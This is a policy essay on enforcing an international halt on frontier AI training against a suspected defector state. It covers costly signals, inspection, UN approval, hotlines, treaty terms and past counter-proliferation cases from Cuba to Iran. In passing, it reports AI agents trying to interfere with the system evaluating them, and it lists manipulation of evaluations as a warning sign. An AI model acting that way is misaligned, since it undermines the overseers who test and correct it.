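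The enforcing states' own voters want to know what the action will cost and whether their government is telling the truth. Their leaders will be tempted to say that the action keeps the country ahead, because that message is popular at home. But it is also exactly what N fears, and N's diplomats will read the same speeches.

### The suspicion that the leaders are freezing their lead

A limit that applies equally to everyone can still keep the leaders ahead. Under MIRI's draft, N could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while American companies could keep using models trained with 500 times as much. N's diplomats could say, with little exaggeration, that the limit freezes the American lead.

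Chinese officials already describe American policy in these terms. They have accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", the Associated Press reported, and the foreign ministry answered Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". China Daily complained in a 12 November editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), that Washington urges cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. Four days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

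American officials have given N plenty of reason to suspect that a halt is meant to protect the American lead in AI. "We are leading China, and all others," Trump wrote in September. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the Shenzhen summit in November he said he was proud that the United States led the world in superintelligence. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who leads the American side of the AI talks with China, argued that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither man was defending a halt, but if the same government later stopped N's project for safety's sake, N would remember these statements.

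Other countries have a similar worry. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian commentary, notes that India has consistently argued that AI governance must not become a way to freeze the gap in capability. It warns that talks between Washington and Beijing could become an effort to set rules for everyone else. A coalition led by both countries would partly calm their fears of each other, but it might confirm India's fear that the rules would keep it behind.

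None of this proves that the safety motive is false. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) recalls AI developers saying in private that their work might need to slow. She thought it fair to ask whether companies leading the race had competitive reasons for wanting this. She found the warnings much harder to dismiss after a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the danger and OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Wagman has spent years among governments that cooperate without trusting each other, having chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, whose lists of risky jurisdictions are discussed above.

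A government that fears superintelligence and one that wants to dominate would both try to halt another state's AI development. The halted state can tell them apart only when the enforcing state has to give something up to impose the halt.

### What would change N's mind

Suppose N's leaders put the chance that the enforcing state seeks domination at 30 per cent. Otherwise, they think, its aim is limited to stopping dangerous training. The enforcing state now declares that its aim is limited. A limited enforcer would always say so, and a dominator would say so 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance of domination becomes

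0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.28

The declaration has moved N's leaders by two percentage points. Now suppose that the enforcing state instead stops its own training above the limit and lets outsiders inspect its data centres. If 90 per cent of limited enforcers would accept this but only 20 per cent of dominators, the chance of domination becomes

0.3 × 0.2 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

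If the enforcing state does both, the figure is about 8 per cent. Political scientists call the halt at home a costly signal. It is persuasive because a state seeking dominance would have to give up the dominance it wanted, whereas a state that only wants to enforce the halt loses some profit.

All of the chances are invented, but changing them shows which features of the signal matter.

| What N observes | Chance if the enforcer's aim is limited | Chance if it seeks domination | N's belief in domination afterwards |
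|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of limited aims | 100 per cent | 90 per cent | 28 per cent |
| A halt at home without inspection | 90 per cent | 70 per cent | 25 per cent |
| A halt at home under inspection | 90 per cent | 20 per cent | 9 per cent |
| A refusal to accept an inspected halt | 10 per cent | 80 per cent | 77 per cent |

If the enforcing state halts its own AI development without inspection, the halt is worth little more than the statement, since a state seeking domination could announce a halt and continue in secret. Once N or anyone else has publicly asked the enforcing state to stop under inspection, refusing seriously damages N's opinion of it, and saying nothing also lowers that opinion.

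The effect also depends on the observer's starting estimate, so the same signal can convince onlookers and leave N's general staff unconvinced. An officer in N who began at 80 per cent would still be at 47 per cent after an inspected halt, and might reasonably keep his missiles ready. A neutral government that began at 10 per cent would end at about 2 per cent.

A change in N's beliefs can change what it does. Suppose that if N complied, a dominator would still punish it with probability 0.8, and a limited enforcer with probability 0.05. With *p* = 0.6 and *C* = 50, as in the earlier calculation, the extra punishment N expects for defiance, (*p* − *q*)*C*, is about 16 at the start, 17 after the statement and 24 after the inspected halt. If the project is worth 20 to N, only the inspected halt makes N stop, although the coalition has threatened nothing new.

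### How convincing a halt at home could be

MIRI's coalition would do what the example recommends, since its members stop first and accept inspectors. But N might still have doubts, because Scher and colleagues would let the technical body use less intrusive checks at sites that matter to national security. They concede that this could hurt the agreement if others thought it unfair. N would expect a dominator to hide its training in an American military data centre, so light checks there would move the signal back towards the table's second row.

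American and Chinese inspectors would have good reason to expose each other's cheating, but N may fear the two powers acting together. N would learn more from Indian or Brazilian engineers at some of the largest American and Chinese sites than from either power's report on the other. The engineers could check that the chips are linked by slow cables, a limit the coalition might also ask N to accept, without seeing any military work.

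The order of events could help too. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version in which members declare all data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and place them under monitoring in the first 10 days, then do the same for those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Nearly all of these data centres belong to the leading powers, so N could watch the biggest sites in the world come under inspection before anyone made a demand of it. They acknowledge that staging also gives states more time to hide chips.

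The restraint that existed in late 2026 was much weaker. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports, from a White House statement, that six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards of internal control by 31 January 2027. These steps are useful but do not stop any training. If 95 per cent of limited enforcers and 80 per cent of dominators would accept such audits, an enforcer's acceptance would lower N's suspicion from 30 to 27 per cent.

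The model leaves out two things that N's leaders would consider. Governments have mixed motives, and an administration can sincerely fear losing control of AI and also enjoy being ahead. Governments also change, and an inspected halt is evidence about the intentions of the people in office today, while a data centre full of idle chips could be training again within days of an election. N should therefore ask how long the enforcing state would need to restart training. If its chips were in small groups linked by slow cables, it would have to rewire whole buildings first, which would give other states some warning.

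### Approval from other states

An enforcing state can also reassure others by asking for approval it might not get. Alexander Thompson studied why the United States took its case against Iraq to the Security Council in 1990, when it could have acted alone. He argued in 2006 that a powerful state signals to foreign leaders that its aims are limited when it goes through the Council, because it accepts delay and limits on what it may do. If the Council approves, foreign publics, who know less, take the approval as a sign that the policy has merit beyond the enforcing state's own interests.

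Erik Voeten had offered a less flattering explanation in 2005. In his view, governments look to the Council for political reassurance about what a war will lead to, not for an impartial judgment of right and wrong. A Council vote shows whether the major powers think the action crosses a line they should defend, and other states use it to coordinate their response. Under either explanation, approval can reassure governments regardless of its legal effect.

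Both accounts suggest that approval means more when it comes from states that could easily have refused it. Suppose the Security Council would approve 60 per cent of limited enforcers' plans but only 5 per cent of dominators'. Its approval would lower N's suspicion that the enforcing state is a dominator from 30 per cent to about 3 per cent, which is lower than an inspected halt would bring it. A failed request would raise it to about 50 per cent. If the enforcing state asked only its close friends, who would approve 95 per cent of limited enforcers' plans and 80 per cent of dominators', their support would lower N's suspicion only to 27 per cent.

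A joint decision by the United States and China would fall in between. It would be strong evidence that neither was using the halt against the other, but both gain if smaller states stay behind. India's support might be better evidence for N, because India has argued against freezing the gap in capability. But The Tribune notes that India belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology and supply chains, so N might not consider India neutral. China would probably prefer the United Nations, since its foreign ministry said in September that it wanted the UN to have the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

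Research on public opinion partly supports the theory. Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter compared American uses of force between 1945 and 2001 and found that presidents gained up to nine more points of approval when the Security Council backed them. The Council's backing may not have caused the gain, because presidents may find it easier to get that backing for popular wars. Survey experiments avoid this problem by telling randomly chosen people that the Council has approved an action and telling others that it hasn't. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found in such experiments that the Council's approval increased Americans' support for using force. Joseph Grieco and co-authors found in 2011 that international approval worked as a second opinion and mattered most to people who doubted the president's judgement but valued the institution.

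The coalition can learn more from these studies about its own voters than about N. Maki Ikeda and Atsushi Tago did survey the public in a third country, and found in 2014 that Japanese respondents were more willing to support an American attack if the Security Council had authorised it. But Japan is an American ally, and none of this research surveyed people in the country under threat. It also dealt with conventional wars, in which respondents could picture what the target had done wrong. A vote about a training run might persuade people less, or it might matter more because they would have so little else to judge by.

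### Warning N, and having a line to call

The coalition loses little by giving advance notice of a reversible measure. If it tells N a week ahead that it will cut off rented computing, N can move its hospitals' records elsewhere. Notice of a strike is harder to give, because N could use the time to put the staff back in the building, turn on its air defences and copy the model to another site.

N could not do much more training in a day, however. In 24 hours its 10,000 chips would perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a thousandth of what it took to train the largest models of 2025. N also could not easily move all of the chips in that time. So if the purpose is to destroy the hardware, a day's warning would let N save the model, which it may have copied already, but might mean that nobody dies. The main objection to a warning is N's air defences, which would be a greater problem for pilots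 than for a cyber operation.

During the action, N's officers need to hear from someone they can question. A message that no ground troops are coming and that the aircraft will turn back at a named point could stop a general from launching missiles, if it reached him in time and he could check it against his radar. A neutral state can pass messages between governments that have no embassies in each other's capitals, as Switzerland has long done for the United States and Iran, but this route is too slow for an attack in progress.

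The most advanced project for a direct line was between Washington and Beijing. Their first AI dialogue took place during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Excluding the controls probably made agreement easier, but it meant the talks didn't address the policy that makes China most suspicious.

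Days later both governments announced the channel, but they used different names for what it covered. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, and the Chinese State Council on "AI incidents". Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the two texts may mean the same thing, but neither government should have to guess what an emergency channel covers.

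Neither side has said what counts as an incident, which is a bigger gap. The Tribune compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. In mid-November the public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

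The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added little that anyone could check. VOA reports that the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions does not appear in any written statement, and TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", but the Chinese account in Global Times mentions only better communication and coordination on safety risks. UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said he expected it to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Before that meeting, the two countries had agreed to build a line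 but had not published any rules for using it.

Even an unfinished line of communication may be worth having. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before they face an emergency. Officials who have spoken every month will probably recognise a strange message sooner than officials who have never met.

For a halt, the channel would need advance definitions of some incidents and a promise by both governments to use the line before either takes an enforcement action anywhere. The definitions could draw on Wagman's warning signs, which include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual jumps in computing. With the promise in place, China would not have to work out from satellite data why American aircraft were flying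 towards N. Since the dialogue grew out of trade talks, each side would also need somebody on duty who can reach the armed forces at night. N is not on this line, so it would need its own.

### What Article XII would make an enforcing state say

MIRI's Article XII requires a state taking protective action to publish a statement that gives the action's protective purpose, names the activities and assets it targets, sets conditions for stopping, and commits the state to stop once N has met them. The article also forbids using an action as a pretext for seizing territory, changing the government or taking resources. These rules address N's worst fears, and the coalition could adopt them for milder measures too.

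The timing requirement is weak because the statement is due when the action begins "or as soon as security permits", and the acting state decides when security permits. A government that struck N on Monday and published its aims on Friday could have rewritten them in between. It could prevent that suspicion by leaving a sealed copy with a neutral state before the strike. On Sunday it could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the statement, which is a short code that anyone can compute from the text but nobody can turn back into the text. N could then check on Friday that the statement matched the code.

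Under the article, an action must end if the technical body certifies that the forbidden activities have ceased, if N verifiably gives up or destroys the relevant chips or other assets, or if the acting state decides that the threat has passed. N controls only the first two. To be certified, it would have to admit inspectors from a body it does not belong to, and giving up its chips would also shut down its chatbot. N might reasonably want a less demanding way to satisfy the coalition.

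A good condition is one that N can meet in a few days and that others can verify. "Link the chips only through slow cables and let engineers check them every month" is a much better condition than "abandon superintelligence", because N could never prove that it had done the latter. The coalition could also lift its measures in stages, restoring rented computing when the engineers arrive and releasing spare parts after their first clean report. N would then find out early whether the coalition keeps its promises, while it still had something to bargain with.

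### Review, compensation and access to safe AI

N would probably trust a panel of engineers and judges from third parties more than the executive council's later review, in which the United States and China could block findings against themselves. A review would also be more credible if the enforcing state had money at stake. For example, the coalition could deposit $310 million, the price of N's chips when new, with a neutral bank before destroying any of them, and the bank would pay N if the panel later found no breach.

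The promise would also indicate how strong the coalition thinks its evidence is. If the chance of a breach is only 27 per cent, as it was for a site that looked suspicious from outside, the coalition would pay about $226 million on average. If inspectors have raised the chance to 97 per cent, it would pay about $9 million on average. A coalition that makes the deposit willingly is therefore probably confident, and it can show this without revealing its spies. This works only if the panel can find out the truth after the chips are gone, so the coalition would have to preserve the records it seized. The deposit is weaker evidence about motives than about facts, because a rich dominator might also consider $310 million a bargain.

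Access to safe AI addresses the frozen lead more directly. Scher and colleagues would let non-parties rent chips in member states under monitoring, though they mention that the coalition could ban this if it needed more pressure. That possibility would give N another reason to fear the coalition.

A model that N can download and run on its own chips would be harder to take away. Chinese companies already promote cheap, open-source models around the world, so China could make such an offer fairly easily. N could adapt the model to its languages without training one from scratch. N could also try to make the model more capable, so the coalition would have to choose one it was willing to see spread. N would still lack the newest models, but if the enforcing states also stopped improving theirs, their progress would not widen the gap.

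### When the limit itself would rise

N needs one set of terms for ending the pressure on it and another for ending the halt for everyone. Without the second set, N could comply fully and never learn when it might train a larger model.

Treaties offer few examples of how to define when a halt has done its job and should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys arms control and environmental agreements, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and finds none that list conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has succeeded. They mostly regulate what happens when one state wants to leave early.

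Lennart Finke considers several ways to decide when to raise a limit on training. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race, whatever the state of safety research. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, though governments might disagree with its view of how much risk is acceptable. Scher and colleagues mention waiting until experts agree that methods for controlling superintelligence work. Finke recommends a combination, in which the limit holds for a fixed period and an organisation founded at the start then sets the conditions for raising it. N would know from the start when the fixed period ends, but not what conditions would follow.

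He would also let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, instead of the twelve in MIRI's draft. He bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. In his scenario, an outsider that was well behind has acquired enough chips to catch up, and the signatories should have time "to stay ahead of the non-signatory".

That is a sensible way to persuade the United States to sign, but N would see it as written confirmation of the suspicion. The coalition could make it less offensive by raising the limit for N on the same day as for its own members, and by giving non-parties a voice in the organisation that sets the conditions. It could also agree that if members withdraw and resume training, every measure against N ends immediately. N would then have less reason to fear that the others would resume while it was still held to the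 halt.

### What the coalition could say to N and to everyone else

Suppose that N has refused inspectors and the coalition puts the chance of a breach at 47 per cent. It has decided on measures short of force, which also spares it the legal problem of threatening an attack. A private letter to N's government might read:

> We think there is about a one in two chance that your facility is training a model above 10²⁴ FLOP. We may be wrong, so we attach the sales records and power data behind this estimate and will correct any error you show us. From noon on Friday our companies will stop renting you computing and will hold your spare parts. We ask you to link your chips only through slow cables and to let three engineers, whom you may choose from the attached list of neutral states, check them. The engineers will not read your code, and you may keep your chips and go on serving your public.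 Our companies will restore your rented computing within two days of the engineers' first clean report and release your spare parts a month later. If you also show the engineers your records and they find no forbidden run, we will pay for your losses from a fund that a neutral bank already holds. We ask for no change in your government, your territory or your other industries, and we will not use force over a project of this size. We hold our own data centres to the same limit, and your engineers may inspect them. You can reach our duty officer on this number at any hour. We will publish this letter in seven days.

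Onlookers should receive the same letter, because N will compare the two versions and any difference will look like the truth slipping out. A covering note could add what they need to decide on their own response:

> Our members approved these measures by vote, and we attach the record of who voted against them. The measures lapse after sixty days unless we vote to renew them. Some of our evidence must stay secret, but engineers from four states outside the coalition have examined it, and we attach their report. We ask you not to sell chips to N while the measures last. We will take no measures against anyone's training below the published limit, whether or not they have joined us. If you think we are mistaken about N, the review panel will hear your evidence.

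The coalition would have to arrange most of this before it suspected anybody, because it could not recruit neutral engineers, fund a bank account and open its own data centres in a few days. In late 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing could honestly have sent the letter, since neither had put its own laboratories under such a limit.

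## Earlier enforcement without unanimous consent

No government is known to have forcibly halted another's AI project. The nearest precedents involve missiles and nuclear programmes. States have several times acted against a weapon, or a suspected one, that another government wanted to keep. Five of these cases illustrate the range of outcomes, from a negotiated withdrawal in thirteen days to a war that was still going on after nine months.

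### Cuba, 1962

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that American spy planes had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Six days later he announced on television that the US Navy would turn back ships carrying offensive weapons to the island. He called this a quarantine because a blockade is traditionally an act of war, and he let food and other ordinary cargo through.

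The Organization of American States backed Kennedy the next day with no votes against. His lawyers relied on that vote rather than on self-defence, partly because they did not want other governments to copy a broad self-defence claim. Their argument was shaky, since the UN Charter requires the Security Council to authorise enforcement by regional bodies, and the Soviet Union had a veto there. But the vote showed that Latin American governments also saw the missiles as a threat, and the photographs presented at the UN made the facts hard to deny.

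The American quarantine of Cuba in 1962 began about 39 hours after President Kennedy announced it, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to order the ships carrying missiles to turn back. The first ship the Americans boarded was a Lebanese freighter chartered by the Soviets. They found no weapons and let it go on to Cuba.

None of this removed the missiles already on the island, just as a chip embargo would not remove the 10,000 chips that State N already has. Soviet crews kept working on the sites while American forces prepared to invade. On 27 October the president's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months if Moscow kept the promise secret. The president also publicly offered not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, whom neither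 side had consulted, refused to admit inspectors, so the Americans counted the missiles on the decks of departing ships.

Both leaders were lucky as well as careful. The US Navy had sent Moscow a description of the small charges it would drop to make submarines surface, but the submarine captains apparently never received it. By some Soviet accounts, one captain thought war had begun and considered firing a nuclear torpedo. American analysts did not know that he had one, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had dozens of smaller nuclear weapons.

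The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba but went on to build a far larger force of long-range missiles at home. Historians disagree about how much the humiliation in Cuba contributed to this buildup.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor in Iraq that had not yet started running. Israel gave no warning, though it had complained about the reactor for years and its agents had damaged the reactor's cores in France in 1979. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but the resolution imposed no penalty and Israel paid nothing.

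Iraq responded by hiding its nuclear work, and did not strike back at Israel. It was already fighting Iran, so its restraint is probably weak evidence of how it interpreted the attack.

Whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb depends first on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter collects estimates of the reactor's potential yearly output, which range from 1 kilogram (the CIA's) to 8 (Israel's). A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have needed about seven and a half months to make enough by Israel's estimate and five years by the CIA's, assuming that nobody stopped it.

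Reiter thinks somebody would have noticed an attempt to make plutonium for a bomb at the reactor. French technicians worked at the site all the time, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have visited as often as every two weeks. Producing enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used extra fuel, and France, the only supplier, could have cut it off.

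After the attack, the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, released his best nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on a bomb. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak lay in ruins while Iraq enriched uranium elsewhere. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures deserve some caution, because former Iraqi scientists gave conflicting accounts and, as Reiter notes, one scientist's co-author later accused that scientist of exaggerating. Arms Control Wonk (2005), a specialist blog, followed up Reiter's footnotes and agreed with his conclusion.

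*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) drew on new Iraqi sources and reached a more mixed verdict. It found that the attack triggered a new, secret weapons programme but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was nevertheless on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. According to USC Dornsife, the article described the effort before 1981 as "both directionless and disorganized". Reiter, however, reports that in December 1979 Saddam had ordered his scientists to build a weapon. If he is right, the attack enlarged a programme that already existed.

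Supporters of the Osirak strike point out that Iraq had no bomb in 1991, when it fought the United States over Kuwait. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, argues that the attacks on Iraq and Syria delayed both nuclear programmes for much longer than the loss of a reactor alone would have. It also says neither attack caused casualties, although Reiter mentions a French technician who died at Osirak.

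The strike's supporters compare what happened with an Iraq that ran Osirak freely, while Reiter compares it with an Iraq under French and international supervision. His comparison seems fairer, because that supervision existed. But he has to assume that France would have kept putting nonproliferation ahead of a valuable customer for a decade, which Israel had reason to doubt in 1981.

### Syria, 2007

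On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. Israel did not admit the strike for more than ten years. Syria complained that Israel had violated its airspace, but it did not retaliate. It denied that the building was a reactor, cleared away the wreckage and put up a new structure on the site. No Arab government protested much, and the Security Council did not condemn the strike as it had condemned Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor. North Korea, which American officials accused of helping to build the Syrian reactor, was one of the few governments to object loudly.

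Several things could explain the silence. Because Israel claimed nothing, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could pretend that little had happened rather than respond to a public humiliation. Israel's prime minister reportedly also sent Assad a private message that he planned no further attacks. Assad could hardly demand sympathy without explaining the building, which Syria had not declared to the IAEA. Arab governments that disliked his alliance with Iran may have been pleased. Syria was also much weaker than Israel and would have lost a war. One case cannot show which of these mattered most.

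The evidence was good by the standards of such cases, but almost nobody saw it beforehand. In April 2008 American officials published photographs taken inside the building. The officials had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush had earlier declined Israel's request to bomb it for much the same reason. The IAEA found traces of uranium at the site in 2008 and concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. By then Syria had stopped cooperating with the investigation.

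No sign has emerged that Syria rebuilt the reactor. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief also by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, suggests why Syria might differ from Iraq or Iran. She thinks it plausible that a strike works best against a state with little nuclear industry, which may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find a willing supplier. A state that has mastered the whole process, she suggests, can rebuild faster and has more people with a stake in rebuilding, and an attack may persuade its leaders that they need the weapon after all.

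### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Of the cases here, the disarmament of Iraq had the strongest mandate. In April 1991, after a coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and sanctions would continue until inspectors confirmed that it had done so.

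The inspectors found nuclear sites that the coalition's air forces had not known about, and supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. But Iraq hid documents and blocked entrances, and it secretly destroyed many weapons on its own without keeping adequate records, so it could not prove later that it had complied. In 1995 one of Saddam's sons-in-law defected and exposed how much Iraq had concealed about its biological weapons. After that, few people believed Iraq's denials, even when they were true.

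The coalition's assurances were no better. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had complied on weapons. The next year Congress made removing Saddam official policy. It also emerged that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on his government. Iraq therefore had less and less to gain by complying, and Saddam had reason to fear that inspectors' notes could be used to bomb his palaces.

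In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days after the chief weapons inspector reported that it was obstructing his work. The inspectors left just before the attack and did not return for almost four years, so the bombing cut off the best source of information about any weapons Iraq still had. Russia, China and France objected to the bombing, and the Security Council never again agreed firmly on how to treat Iraq.

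Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after a unanimous Security Council resolution and while an American army gathered nearby. They carried out several hundred inspections and found no active programme. The United States relied instead on intelligence that turned out to be wrong, including an informant's invented story of mobile biological laboratories. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA announced that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

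President Bush gave Iraq 48 hours' public warning, but he demanded that Saddam and his sons leave the country, so Iraq could no longer avoid war by doing anything about its weapons. The invasion began on 20 March without a new Security Council resolution and against the opposition of France, Germany and Russia. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of banned weapons.

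Inspections and sanctions had worked in Iraq, but the people enforcing them did not believe it. Saddam contributed to their disbelief, apparently because he wanted Iran to think he might still have dangerous weapons. Braut-Hegghammer is more critical of the enforcement, judging that air strikes in those years were largely ineffectual, containment crumbled and regime change was disastrous. In April 2003, North Korea's government said the Iraq war showed the need for a powerful deterrent.

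### Iran, June 2025

Iran admitted enriching uranium but denied wanting a bomb. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. That was enough for ten bombs if enriched further. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA thought Iran had stopped designing a warhead in 2003, although Israel and some experts believed it had secretly continued parts of that work.

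Israel attacked Iran in the middle of negotiations. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, but Israel began bombing first (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). Nobody from the agency has seen the plant, and its exact location is still uncertain. On 19 June President Donald Trump gave himself up to two weeks to decide whether to join the attack. Three days later, American aircraft and missiles hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

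Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) says that Israel justified its strikes on Iran as anticipatory self-defence in a letter to the UN, and that the United States claimed collective self-defence. It considers the strikes illegal, and reports criticism that the American letter did not show an imminent attack. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) also says that the American strike advanced "vital United States interests" by eliminating Iran's nuclear programme, which is a motive rather than a legal ground. In a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated, Iran called the American strike aggression under a "false pretence of pre-emptive self-defence". Iran also cited the Osirak resolution, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025). The Security Council had condemned Israel within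 two weeks of the Osirak strike in 1981, but in 2025 the United States was one of the attackers and could veto a resolution.

Iran responded to the United States with a small missile attack on an American base in Qatar. It gave notice beforehand, nobody died, and a ceasefire followed within a day. American media had reported that the United States privately told Iran it planned no more strikes and did not seek to overthrow the Iranian government.

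Iran also suspended cooperation with the IAEA and accused it of helping the attackers. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, "vigorously" rejected the accusation (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*). Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo that September to restart inspections. By late October inspectors were working at some Iranian sites but not at the three that the United States had bombed.

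### Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026, again during negotiations, the United States and Israel attacked on a much larger scale. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and American officials gave regime change as one of several aims. McBrien, of the legal publication Lawfare, describes a letter in which the United States told the UN that the attack was part of an existing "international armed conflict". On that view, the United States presumably did not need to show that a new Iranian attack was imminent. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) plainly does not accept this justification.

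This time Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and allies across the Gulf. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz to most traffic, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. The UN secretary-general and many governments condemned the American and Israeli attack, but the Security Council condemned Iran's strikes on its neighbours, and four Gulf states eventually attacked Iran. Truces in April and June broke down. In July American intelligence judged further strikes unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position*, 2026). The war was still going on at the end of November.

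Trump said that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, but the Pentagon put the delay at about two years, and a leaked early assessment put it at a few months. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026) reports a later American estimate that Iran would have needed three to six months to build a bomb before June 2025 and nine months to a year afterwards. Two months of war in 2026 did not change the estimate, partly because the American attacks that year mostly hit other targets and because Iran probably keeps its enriched uranium too deep for American bombs. Israel's killing of nuclear scientists may have delayed Iran longer than the estimate suggests, since a former inspector quoted in the report thinks that practical know-how can be destroyed even if knowledge cannot.

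The estimate counts from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, so a longer building time helps the United States only if somebody notices the decision. Suppose that before the strikes, inspectors would have noticed within one month (the detection times in this example are invented). With three to six months of building time, the United States would have had two to five months left to respond. If noticing would take eight months after the strikes, without inspectors, a building time of nine months to a year leaves only one to four months. A strike shortens the time left to respond whenever it delays detection by more than it delays the weapon. Israeli and American spies had penetrated Iran deeply, so the real loss of time may be smaller than in this example.

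But the IAEA did lose inspections in Iran. Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reported that the agency's board demanded urgent access in June 2026. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council. In November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It suggested that Iran restore access in small steps. Its inspectors had recently visited only one facility, the Bushehr power plant.

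Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the bombed sites, according to Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026). That could mean Iran had stopped or was working somewhere else. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes alarm over another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

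On 15 November, an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out IAEA access to the bombed sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He said the agency probably wanted to see how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Whether or not he believed this, the attacker could use an inspector's report on a bombed building to decide whether to bomb it again.

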